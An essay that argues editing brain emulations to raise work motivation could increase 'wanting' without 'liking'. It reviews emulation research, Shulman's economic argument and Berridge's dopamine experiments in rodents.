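# Wanting without liking as a hazard of boosting motivation in brain emulations

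## Emulated workers and the proposal to make them more driven

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human being. Several writers on the subject expect that emulated people, if they ever exist, would do a large share of the world's paid work, and that whoever ran them would look for ways to get more work out of each. One obvious way would be to raise their motivation, but research by Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, suggests that this is risky. Wanting a goal and enjoying reaching it depend on partly different systems in the brain, and wanting can increase without any increase in enjoyment. An edit that made an emulated worker more driven might therefore produce someone who pursues tasks compulsively and enjoys them no more than before, or less.

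### What an emulation is, and how far the work has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that it had none.

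An emulation of a keen worker would contain something like a human reward system because it has to reproduce the causes of the person's keenness, whereas a program that merely imitates a keen worker need not contain one.

So far, researchers have modelled only small nervous systems with any completeness. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl and some basic responses to sensory input. Even for this animal, Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording that covers more than about half of the neurons at once.

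In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, into a running model. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the team gave every neuron the same electrical settings and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its value in the wiring diagram by a single constant, which they tuned by trial and error. This simple model still produced recognisable feeding and grooming responses. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected it to a simulated body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop in which brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds while the fly walks toward food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats.

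Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, but other neuroscientists disputed the claim. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team attached a worm's wiring diagram to the same kind of fly body, trained a network to translate between the two, and got a fly that walked. So a walking fly is weak evidence that the brain model controlling it is accurate. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded that the company's fly is not a full copy.

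In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a newer map of the brain and central nervous system, this one from a male fruit fly, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. It covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon used it to play video games. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" after finding that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

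Larger brains are much further off. The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo (UEC 2025) reported a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, about a seventh of those in a mouse's brain, and 26 billion synapses. The largest attempt at a human brain was in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120th of natural speed. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and it gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

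Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The mouse could take ten years longer, and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) also puts a human emulation a few decades away, but the two forecasts are hardly independent, since one of the institute's investigators co-wrote the 2025 report. Schons adds that the first human emulations will probably be generic, built from many people's data rather than copied from one person. A generic emulation would not meet the definition above, but it would still have a human reward system, so the hazard would apply to it in much the same way.

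For motivation, the most important gap in current models is in brain chemistry. Neurons pass fast signals to one another across synapses, but the brain also uses neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on whether they include no neuromodulators, one, or several interacting systems, and conclude that models still largely omit neuromodulation. This could matter a lot even in the tiny worm, where researchers have found 461 pairings between signalling peptides and their receptors. When one group stimulated the worm's neurons, the activity often spread differently from how the wiring predicted, because chemicals were carrying signals outside the synapses. Eon Systems lists internal state, learning and hormonal changes among the things its fly mostly lacks, and notes that a real fly responds differently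 to the same taste when it is hungry and when it is full.

A change to motivation would work through hunger, arousal and learning. Today's whole-brain models lack these systems, so they can't be used to test the hazard. A human emulation good enough to hold a job would almost certainly need them, and Schons counts modulatory systems among the parts that any viable emulation must include.

### Shulman's case for edited workers

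*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives an early and influential explanation of why anyone would edit an emulated person. The paper is mainly about "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, but editing is part of its argument throughout.

Human output varies with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and stops during sleep. Because software is easy to copy and delete, an employer could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy from that state whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

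Copying also makes experiments easier. A developer could put thousands or millions of copies of one person through different kinds of training, measure how each performed, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. The developer could also test changes to the software itself that mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. A few might raise productivity, and a few would be enough, because the developer could delete the failures and reuse the hardware. Developers could also select copies for their motives, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software to find the ones with the loyalties they wanted.

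As long as a skilled emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, someone gains by making another copy. The extra copies push wages down and hardware prices up until an emulated worker earns just enough to keep running. Even a modest gain in productivity then lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware. Shulman argues that regulation in one country would not hold for long, because an economy of emulations might double every few weeks and a country without the rules could pull far ahead. If some edits raise output but also increase the risk of insanity or changed values, competition "could force widespread adoption of the risky changes", a point Shulman credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Over time this might produce a population that earlier generations would have thought worthless, a worry that goes back to Bostrom's 2004 warning that competition could eliminate happiness from the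 future.

If emulations exist, the early steps of this argument look solid, because any program can be copied, saved and deleted. The scale is more doubtful, at least at first. The forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that running one human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. With requirements that high, nobody will be testing edits on a million copies. The memo also predicts that artificial general intelligence will come first, probably within five to ten years. If other software already does most jobs more cheaply, the market for emulated labour might never become as crowded as Shulman describes. Shulman's argument, however, is explicitly about a later stage, when emulations are cheap enough to replace human workers.

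The economist Robin Hanson objected to a different part of Shulman's argument. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that contracts, property rights and trade would deliver most of the gains from coordination without requiring workers who share one set of values. Shulman's experiments do need copies that accept deletion, but Hanson's scenario would include such copies too, since copies could agree before their creation to a life that ends when they can no longer pay for it. Hanson did not address the step about risky edits.

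Hanson does make one relevant remark, though, which is that evolution has long fitted human minds to loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction would probably impair something else, such as mental agility. The same could be true of drive. If evolution has already balanced effort against everything else a person needs, more effort will mean less of something else. Employers would notice if the work got worse, but they might not notice if the workers lost enjoyment instead.

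Shulman lists boredom with repetitive tasks among the things that hold human workers back, and the effects of drugs among those to mimic. A motivation edit, meaning a deliberate change to an emulation to make it pursue its work harder or longer, follows naturally from the two. However, Shulman never proposes raising motivation as such, and he does not say which edits would win.

### Wanting, liking, learning and cognitive desire

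"Motivation" covers several things that usually occur together. Suppose a phone buzzes while its owner is having dinner with an old friend. From thousands of earlier buzzes, the owner has learned that the sound means a message. This is reward learning, in which the brain learns which cues predict which rewards. The owner also feels a pull away from the conversation and starts to reach for the phone. This pull is wanting. If the owner reads the message, they may feel a small flash of pleasure, which is liking, or they may feel nothing much. Throughout, the owner thinks, on reflection, that the evening would go better if they left the phone alone. Their wish to leave it alone is a cognitive desire, a desire for something one judges good or worth doing.

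Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, uses the term incentive salience for the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on attention and action. He also calls this 'wanting', in quotation marks, to distinguish it from deliberate wanting. Liking is the hedonic impact of a reward, the pleasure it gives when it arrives. Berridge treats both as processes that observers can detect in behaviour or physiology, and that may or may not come with a conscious feeling. For example, a person can be reaching for their phone before they notice any urge to do so.

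These processes usually work together. Someone decides to cook dinner, the smell of onions makes them more eager to start, and the food tastes good. On Berridge's account, incentive salience ordinarily strengthens cognitive desires in this way, but each can occur without the other, and the same is true of wanting and liking.

Wanting depends heavily on the mesolimbic dopamine pathway, which runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and related areas. Liking depends on hedonic hotspots, small brain sites where certain chemical signals, such as opioids, increase pleasure. Berridge describes the circuitry for wanting as large and robust, and the circuitry for liking as smaller and relatively fragile. If he is right, someone trying to raise a worker's motivation by trial and error might well find ways to increase wanting first. Berridge does not make this claim about engineering.

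### The hazard as an argument

The worry about driven emulations combines two literatures that have seldom been connected. Shulman's paper never mentions dopamine or any difference between wanting and liking, while Berridge writes about rats, patients and people with addictions. Bostrom and Hanson have both discussed whether emulated workers would be happy, but no published work seems to apply Berridge's distinction to emulations in any detail, though a forum post or essay may have made the link in passing.

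The memo on emulation and the AI transition comes close to describing this hazard. It notes that most current models hold the strength of every connection fixed and so cannot learn, and that the rules by which real synapses change over hours and days are poorly understood. An emulation with slightly wrong rules, it suggests, might resemble the original person after chronic exposure to a drug, recognisably similar but with altered learning and emotional regulation. The memo is discussing modelling errors, not deliberate edits, but its example suggests that an emulation could have a disturbed reward system before anybody tried to improve it.

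Put together, the two literatures suggest the following argument:

1. Emulated people will one day do paid work, and the firms that run them will be able to edit them, try the edits on many copies and keep whatever raises output.
2. In the human brain, wanting can rise while liking stays level or falls, and an emulation faithful enough to do a person's job will share this feature.
3. Some of the edits that raise output will work by raising wanting, without raising liking to match.
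4. Wanting that is strong enough, and lasts long enough, becomes a motivational compulsion: the worker can resist it at times, but in the long run it carries choice with it, even against cognitive desire.
5. Competition will spread such edits, because customers pay for output, and will not reliably supply the missing enjoyment.
6. Firms, customers and perhaps the workers themselves will find it hard to tell a worker who wants without liking from one who loves the job.
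7. Being in this state is bad for the worker.

If all seven hold, a competitive economy of emulations could contain a great many workers who cannot stop working on their tasks, get little pleasure from them, and look like model employees from the outside.

Some of the premises are better supported than others. Premise 1 comes from Shulman and depends on forecasts about technology that could be wrong by decades. The first half of premise 2 is Berridge's central finding, and the second half follows from what an emulation is. Premise 3 is an inference, and the argument depends heavily on it. It could come true without any firm trying to increase wanting, because a search that scores copies only on output will keep an edit that makes them work longer, whatever the edit does to their pleasure. But an edit might instead raise output by improving memory or removing fatigue, or it might make the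 work more enjoyable, and then the hazard would not arise. Premise 4 draws on research on addiction, and applying that research to tasks like writing reports or checking invoices is also an inference.

Premise 5 claims more than Shulman does. Shulman argues that competition would favour risky edits in general but does not discuss this one. Workers who like their work may also do it better. If so, competition would favour keeping liking intact, and the argument would be much weaker.

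A weaker version of the argument could still hold if premise 6 is false. If the state were easy to detect, regulators or the workers could object to it, and firms that cared could undo the edit. Premise 7 is partly philosophical, because it requires that an emulation can be well or badly off. Shulman deliberately avoids that question in his economic argument, since an emulation that behaves enough like a person can replace one at work whether or not it has mental states.

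## The evidence that wanting and liking are separate

The hazard depends on the biological claim that the desire for a reward can increase while the pleasure it gives stays the same or decreases. Berridge and his colleagues, who found evidence for this, did not expect it. Berridge recalls that until the late 1980s they saw wanting and liking as two aspects of the same thing. Like most neuroscientists at the time, they also believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Roy Wise, who put that view most clearly, wrote of dopamine signals becoming "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and ‘yumminess’".

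If this view had been right, a motivation edit that worked through dopamine would be fairly benign, because a worker who felt more drawn to its tasks would also enjoy them more. But Wise later withdrew the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure. Berridge and Robinson's review *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998) reports this change and also contains the most important experiments on the question.

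Wanting and liking had looked inseparable partly because of how researchers measured reward. They recorded how often a rat pressed a lever for food, how much it ate, or which of two dishes it chose. All of these measure how strongly the food attracts the animal. The researchers assumed that the animal liked whatever it worked for, so they could not have detected wanting changing without liking, or liking without wanting.

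Recordings from dopamine neurons had already suggested that dopamine might not signal pleasure. In untrained monkeys, the neurons fired when a tasty liquid reached the mouth. After many pairings with a light, they fired at the light and often stopped responding to the liquid. In rats that pressed a lever for heroin, presumed dopamine neurons grew more active over the about 40 seconds before each press and less active after the drug arrived. If the neurons signaled pleasure, their activity should have peaked when the pleasure did. But Berridge and Robinson accept that recordings can't show what dopamine causes, since neurons can be active alongside a process without causing it. A stronger test is to change the amount of dopamine and see whether pursuit, pleasure or both change.

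### Measuring liking from the face

On the day they are born, babies lick their lips and push out their tongues at a sweet taste, and gape at a bitter one. Berridge (2009), in *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards*, describes matching expressions in orangutans, chimpanzees, monkeys, rats and mice. The duration of the movements scales roughly with body size across species, so a gorilla's tongue protrusion is slow and a rat's is quick. Berridge infers that the expressions have a single evolutionary origin and share brain circuits, so findings in rats are likely to apply to people.

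The taste-reactivity test counts these expressions. Berridge and Robinson implanted a thin tube that opened inside each rat's cheek and ran a millilitre of solution through it over one minute, while a camera filmed the rat's mouth in a mirror below a transparent floor. They then watched the video in slow motion and counted paw licks and sideways or rhythmic tongue protrusions as liking, and gapes, chin rubs, flailing forelimbs and several other movements as disgust. They counted long bouts of licking in blocks of two or five seconds so that the most common movements did not outweigh the rest.

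Because the experimenter puts the sugar in the rat's mouth, the rat does not have to notice it, approach it or work for it. Even an animal that has stopped eating altogether can react to what it tastes.

The reaction changes with the same things that change people's ratings of how pleasant a taste is, which suggests that it is a sign of pleasure. Hunger makes sweet things more pleasant to people and increases rats' liking reactions to them. A shortage of salt has the same effect for salty tastes in both species. People who fall ill after eating something often come to find it disgusting, and rats that fall ill after eating something gape at its taste, even if they used to like it.

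These parallels might also fit a measure of appetite, the animal's readiness to eat, but eating and facial reactions sometimes separate. Rats with damage to the central amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, did not drink more salt water when they were short of salt, or even swallow more when an experimenter ran it into their mouths. Yet their liking reactions to salt rose just as they do in healthy rats. Satiety also separates the two. A rat that has eaten its fill refuses more food and shows fewer liking reactions, but it does not start to show disgust, even after swallowing up to a tenth of its body weight.

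Evidence from people suggests that facial reactions track how pleasant a solution is rather than how sweet it tastes. People who have learned an aversion to a sweet food report that it tastes as sweet as before but is now unpleasant. Opioid-blocking drugs change how pleasant people find a food without changing how sweet it tastes to them, and opioid drugs change rats' facial reactions in much the same way.

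A harder objection is that the reactions may be mere reflexes. A rat whose brainstem has lost its connection to the forebrain still reacts normally to sweet and bitter tastes, and so do babies born without a forebrain. Berridge replies that babies without a forebrain also cry, but nobody concludes that an ordinary baby's cry is only a reflex. In an intact animal, the forebrain controls the circuits below it. Drugs injected into small parts of a rat's forebrain can double its liking reactions to sugar, and a rat with an isolated brainstem can't learn to find a sweet taste disgusting. This reply seems good enough for how researchers use the test, which is to compare intact animals before and after some change. Whether the reactions reveal felt pleasure is a separate and less settled question.

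### Removing dopamine

In their main experiment, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that kills dopamine neurons, at a point where the dopamine fibres from two midbrain regions run close together. They gave ten other rats an injection without the toxin. Most of the poisoned rats stopped eating and drinking, and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them through a stomach tube. Rats in this condition can still walk, chew, swallow and groom, but they don't use those movements to get food, even when it is right in front of them.

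The researchers kept only the 12 rats that refused all food throughout the tests, to find out whether liking could survive once wanting had gone. These rats had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum, the upper part of a large structure deep in the forebrain, and 74% in the nucleus accumbens below it. Eight had lost more than 98% in the dorsal striatum, but their losses in the accumbens averaged 85%. Only three had lost more than 99% in both regions. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats with 98 to 99% depletion in both regions, but that description strictly fits only those three.

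The poisoned rats still showed as many liking reactions to sugar as the healthy ones, and they reacted more to a strong solution than to a weak one. Their reactions to bitter quinine were also normal. The eight rats with the greatest losses in the dorsal striatum showed slightly more liking than healthy rats, averaging 5.9 against 3.3, but this difference disappeared in the three with the most complete losses.

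Berridge and Robinson also tested whether the rats' liking reactions were only reflexes, left over after the toxin had cut the face off from forebrain control. They gave eight of the poisoned rats a new sweet drink and then injected lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings, these rats switched from liking to disgust just as healthy rats did. An isolated brainstem can't learn this, so the forebrain still controlled the reactions. The result also meant that rats with very little dopamine could learn a new value for a reward, at least when the value fell. The evidence from the three most depleted rats was less clear. All three showed more disgust, but one still showed as much liking as before.

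The researchers then tested whether liking could still rise. Diazepam, the sedative sold as Valium, increases liking reactions in normal rats, and it also increased them in the poisoned rats. In the three most depleted rats, the average score rose from 4.65 to 14.3, but three animals were too few for this to reach statistical significance.

Researchers can also test whether wanting and liking are separate without killing neurons, by using drugs that block dopamine receptors. These drugs make rats work less for food and eat less of it. Another group, led by Parker, at first seemed to find that one of the drugs, pimozide, also reduced liking when a taste lasted several minutes. The two laboratories repeated the work together and could not reproduce the drop in liking. They found instead that rats on the drug had trouble keeping up any vigorous reaction for that long, which looks more like a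 problem with movement than with liking.

Geneticists have bred mice that cannot make dopamine. These mice starve, even with palatable food in the cage, unless they are given L-dopa, which the body converts to dopamine. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, tried to teach such mice to press one of two levers for food. (This is Siobhan Robinson, not Berridge's co-author Terry Robinson.) With L-dopa the mice learned as well as normal mice, but without it they would not do the task. Caffeine got them moving, but they still showed no preference for the lever that produced food.

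In 2003 Cannon and Palmiter found that mice without dopamine still preferred sweetened water to plain water. *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice* reports that such mice also chose to spend time where they had previously received morphine, provided that they had caffeine or L-dopa during the test. By Berridge and Robinson's classification, choosing a drink and returning to a place are signs of wanting, so these results suggest that some wanting survives without dopamine, although researchers often cite experiments like these as evidence of liking without dopamine. Berridge and Robinson themselves warn that dopamine neurons may not be the only source of wanting, or even the main one. If so, an edit to an emulation could increase wanting through dopamine, and perhaps through other systems too.

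Other groups have lowered dopamine signalling in less drastic ways. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, describes animals with too many D2 dopamine receptors, which worked less for a reward but kept their liking reactions. *Dissociation of wanting and liking in the sucrose preference test* concerns rats with extra dopamine transporter, the protein that carries released dopamine back into the cell, leaving less of it outside. The study used the amount of sugar water a rat drank to measure wanting and its preference for sugar water over plain water to measure liking, and concluded that these separated as well. This result is useful because it comes from a different laboratory, but it depends on accepting preference as a measure of liking.

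Some evidence from people also supports the separation. Patients with Parkinson's disease lose much of their dopamine, and doctors have often described them as unable to feel pleasure. But according to Robinson and Berridge, these patients give normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

### Adding dopamine

An employer who wanted more driven workers would try to increase their motivation, so experiments that raise dopamine come closer to the hazard. The best known used mice with a mutation that left them only 10% of the normal amount of dopamine transporter, which clears dopamine from synapses. As a result, they had 70% more dopamine in their synapses. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, Peciña and colleagues (2003) trained these mice to run down a runway to a sweet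 reward. The mutants left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less, resisted distractions better and took a more direct path to the goal. They also ate and drank more in their home cages. But when the researchers put sugar in the animals' mouths, the mutants showed no more liking reactions than ordinary mice.

This is much like the behavior an employer might hope for in a worker. An observer who saw the mutant mice only on the runway would probably conclude that they loved the reward.

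The mutants also needed fewer trials to learn the task, so perhaps they ran faster because they had learned more. *Dopamine scales performance in the absence of new learning* (2006) reports a test of this explanation in mice whose mutation could be switched on at a chosen time. The researchers trained the mice first and raised their dopamine afterwards, and the mice then worked harder at what they already knew. An emulation of a skilled worker would also already be trained, so an edit that worked only by improving learning would be less useful to an employer than one that improved performance immediately.

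Amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, shows how brief the extra wanting can be. Berridge's laboratory taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, and in separate sessions taught them that a 30-second light meant free sugar. They then injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens and returned the rats to the box with no sugar available, switching the light on from time to time. A second lever that had never produced sugar was included to check for general restlessness. The rats pressed more when the light came on, and amphetamine made these bursts much larger. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, stress that the drug magnified wanting only while the cue was present.

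No rat received any sugar during these tests, so extra pleasure from eating it could not explain the extra pressing. In other rats, the same doses did not increase liking reactions to a bittersweet solution. The bittersweet solution suited this test because a very sweet one might already have produced the maximum number of liking reactions.

An older experiment comes even closer to the worst version of the hazard. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein passed a current through rats' lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger, and the rats ate avidly while it was on. If the current had made food taste better, their liking reactions should have increased, but they didn't. If anything, the rats showed slightly more disgust. Berridge and Robinson conclude that the rats ate more even though the food tasted worse to them. The current affected many systems besides dopamine, so dopamine alone may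 not explain the result. But the experiment shows that an intervention can make an animal pursue something more strongly while enjoying it no more, and perhaps less.

Not all the evidence supports this separation. *Dopamine levels modulate the updating of tastant values* reports that mice with no dopamine transporter, whose dopamine is always high, developed a stronger bias towards sugar water in a single-bottle task than their normal littermates did. This may mean that extra dopamine makes sugar more pleasant, but it could also reflect stronger wanting, since drinking from a bottle involves both wanting and liking. Rossi and Yin (2015), in *Elevated dopamine alters consummatory pattern generation and increases behavioral variability during learning*, found that mice with the same mutation also lick at a higher rate, because they carry on for longer once they have started. An animal that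 finds it hard to stop licking will look as if it likes the drink more. The facial test avoids some of this problem. It does count tongue movements, so a general increase in licking should have raised the scores of Peciña and colleagues' mice, but their scores stayed level.

Some researchers doubt that dopamine makes rewards more attractive, and think it instead makes animals more willing to spend effort. *Putting desire on a budget* supports this view, but agrees that extra dopamine does not make food more pleasant. How an edit would change a worker's behaviour depends on which view is right, but neither view gives reason to expect that the worker would enjoy the job more.

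### What does increase liking

Researchers have found only a few chemical systems that increase liking, and these work only in the hedonic hotspots. Besides opioids, they include endocannabinoids (the brain's own counterparts to the active compounds in cannabis) and orexin (which is involved in hunger and arousal).

The best-studied hotspot is in the upper front part of the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens. In a rat it takes up about a cubic millimetre, which is 30% of the medial shell and less than 10% of the whole accumbens. Berridge and colleagues report that injecting DAMGO there, a drug that activates one kind of opioid receptor, doubles or triples a rat's liking reactions to sugar. At almost any other point in the accumbens, the drug makes rats eat just as much extra food without increasing liking. In one area further back, called a coldspot, it makes rats eat more but reduces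 their liking. The drug can therefore increase wanting at two sites a few millimetres apart while having opposite effects on liking.

The back half of the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output, contains another hotspot. DAMGO doubles liking there too. Drugs that block GABA-A, a common inhibitory receptor, increase eating wherever researchers inject them in the ventral pallidum, but they don't increase liking at any of those sites.

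Liking can be called fragile because the hotspots are small and depend on each other. If researchers stimulate the accumbens hotspot while blocking opioid receptors in the ventral pallidum, the increase in liking disappears, but much of the increase in eating remains. Extra liking seems to need several sites to act at once, while extra wanting can start from many places and is harder to disrupt. Berridge and colleagues suggest that this may be why people and animals can come to want a reward more than they like it.

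If the human brain is arranged like a rat's, far more sites would increase wanting alone than would increase both wanting and liking. A firm editing emulations by trial and error would therefore be more likely to increase wanting alone, though nobody has run such a search, even in rats.

The known liking system has grown, however. In 2009 the confirmed forebrain hotspots were the two in the accumbens and the ventral pallidum. By 2026 the list also included parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula, both in the outer layer of the brain, and a site in the brainstem. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) added one in the olfactory tubercle, an area under the accumbens that receives signals about smell. Murata and Berridge injected three drugs there and gave the rats a weak sugar solution. In 13 rats with injections near the middle of the brain, liking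 reactions rose to 173% of their usual level with DAMGO, 183% with orexin and 198% with muscimol, which activates GABA-A receptors. In 12 rats with injections further to the side, none of the drugs increased liking reactions, and DAMGO cut them to 61%.

So hotspots may seem scarce partly because of where researchers had looked. An engineer working on an emulation could also reach every site at once, which no injection can do. Once someone had found the human equivalents of these sites, it could become possible to increase liking deliberately, though increasing it by accident may be unlikely.

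In the 2026 experiment, the drugs did not produce any liking reactions before the sugar arrived. They only strengthened an existing pleasure, so a similar edit might do little for a worker whose task offered nothing to enjoy. DAMGO also increased activity in distant parts of the brain, although after correction for the number of areas tested, the only clear increase was in the ventral tegmental area, where the mesolimbic dopamine pathway begins. In the two older hotspots, DAMGO increases eating as well as liking. Raising liking therefore seems to raise wanting somewhat, at least at these sites, while raising wanting through dopamine does not raise liking. If that holds in people, a firm that edited its workers to enjoy their tasks more might also get some extra drive from them.

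### Recent challenges

The separation still has critics. Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), calls it an "apparent dissociation". On Rolls's theory, genes specify certain goals, and each specification both makes an animal work for the goal and produces an emotional state when the animal reaches it. This is efficient because genes do not have to specify each reward twice.

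The argument explains well why wanting and liking usually go together, but two processes can share a target and still vary separately in strength. Peciña and colleagues' mice wanted and liked the same sugar, but only their wanting had increased. Rolls also accepts that dopamine controls the learned pull of cues and that this pull contributes to addiction, which is most of what the hazard requires.

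*Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025) raises a more specific difficulty. Researchers gave rats sugar solution through a tube in the mouth while recording dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. Some rats were then made ill with a lithium chloride injection straight after the sugar, and others got the injection on a different day. When the rats received sugar again, dopamine release was much lower in those that had learned to associate it with illness and unchanged in the others. The sugar was the same, so the dopamine release must have depended on what the sugar had come to mean to the rat.

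Dopamine would behave in this way if it produced pleasure. But Berridge and Robinson had used almost the same procedure on their rats with hardly any dopamine, and those rats still switched from liking to disgust. The simplest reading of the two experiments is that dopamine release follows a change in liking rather than causing it. In a normal brain, this link would help keep wanting in line with liking, because a reward would become less attractive once it turned unpleasant. A motivation edit that kept dopamine activity high however the worker experienced the task might break this link, and the worker could then lose one of the ordinary signals to stop.

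In a 2026 study, *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, people with and without depression separately rated how much they liked and wanted each of seven snacks when they saw pictures of them, when they looked at and smelled the real ones, and when they tasted them several times. Depression weakened their response to food before they ate it but left their response to eating it intact. This resembles the Parkinson's patients, who enjoy a milkshake but would not have gone to get it. The study is weaker evidence about dopamine, because depression affects much more than one chemical. The ratings also can't separate wanting from cognitive desire, since someone who reports wanting a snack may be describing either.

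### From sugar to skilled work

One doubt about applying these results to an emulated worker is whether a rat's face reveals felt pleasure. Berridge and Robinson describe the test as measuring a reaction that normally accompanies pleasure but can occur without it, as it almost certainly does in an animal with only a brainstem. The rodent experiments therefore show only that extra dopamine leaves this reaction unchanged. Extending this finding to felt pleasure depends on parallels with people's ratings, and those parallels are fairly close for food.

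The test also can't detect any pleasure in pursuing a reward, because it begins when the reward is already in the mouth. An animal with extra dopamine might enjoy running towards the sugar more, even if it enjoyed the sugar no more than before. People do report euphoria from drugs that release dopamine, and Berridge and Robinson list this among the possible problems for their theory. For a worker, the pursuit could be most of the job. An edit that made the hours of effort more exciting without making the finished product more satisfying would have a mixed outcome, but a much better one than wanting without liking.

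The other doubt is whether the findings apply to rewards other than taste. Nearly all the causal evidence on liking concerns sugar and a few other tastes, because rats respond to tastes with facial expressions that researchers can count. Finishing a report or solving a programming problem produces no such expression. The pleasure in that work may depend on pride, curiosity or the good opinion of colleagues, most of which have no obvious equivalent for a rat in a test chamber.

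Some evidence suggests that different rewards share brain machinery. Berridge and colleagues report that, in human brain imaging, cocaine, sex, food and money all activate the ventral pallidum, including the part that corresponds to the rat's hotspot. Playing a tank-combat video game, which is at least a skilled task with a goal, changes activity in regions that receive dopamine. But imaging can't show which of these activations cause pleasure, and the experiments that could show it involve injecting drugs into the brain.

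Work may also differ from the runway and lever experiments in what the worker comes to want. In those experiments, the animals ran or pressed a lever to get something they wanted. Berridge and colleagues speculate that actions can become wanted in their own right, through dopamine pathways that overlap with the mesolimbic one. If so, an edited programmer might want to write code whether or not the program was useful. The experiments with sugar do not test this idea.

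The evidence for the two halves of the claim is therefore uneven. Studies of food, drugs, money and games support the idea that dopamine drives the pursuit of many kinds of reward. The best evidence that extra dopamine adds nothing to the pleasure of a reward comes from experiments with sugar in rats and mice, mostly by one laboratory and its collaborators. An emulated programmer would have the same reasons as a human to enjoy solving a problem, and the taste experiments don't establish how much, if anything, extra dopamine would add to that enjoyment.

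## What a motivation edit would change

An edit could get more work out of someone by changing what they expect from a task, how strongly that expectation pulls on them, how burdensome effort seems to them, or how pleasant the task is. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) built a mathematical model in which the pull can change while the expectation and the pleasure stay the same. They tested it on rats, using cues for sugar and salt, but it gives a fairly exact idea of what increasing only an emulation's wanting would mean.

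### Learned value and gain

The model begins with ordinary reward learning. An animal that has met a cue many times has a learned value for it, V, which is the total reward it has come to expect from that point on:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The r terms are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whenever a reward is better or worse than expected, V moves a little towards what actually happened.

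McClure, Daw and Montague, in *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (2003), had proposed that wanting simply is this learned value. Zhang and colleagues thought that something was missing, because a cue for food pulls harder on a hungry animal than on a full one, even if both have learned the same things about it. They added a gain, κ, which stands for the current state of the brain, including the effects of hunger, satiety and drugs. In its simplest form, the model is:

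pull of a cue = κ × V

If the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. The pull grows when κ is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In one of the team's simulations, the learned value of a cue levels off near 1.3. Raising κ to 5 lifts the pull above 6 in a single step, without further learning.

Multiplication can't make a repellent thing attractive, since multiplying a negative value by a larger κ only makes it more negative. For cases where the pull changes sign, Zhang and colleagues use an additive form, V + log κ. When κ is 5, this raises a cue with a learned value of about −1.3 to slightly above zero. Flipping the sign of κ would also make the cue attractive, but it would reverse the animal's order of preference, so that the best of three salty drinks became the worst.

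Whether the increase is multiplicative or additive could matter a lot for an edited worker. If someone dreads checking invoices, a multiplicative increase would make them dread it more, while an additive one could draw them to it. Nobody knows which form would apply to disliked work.

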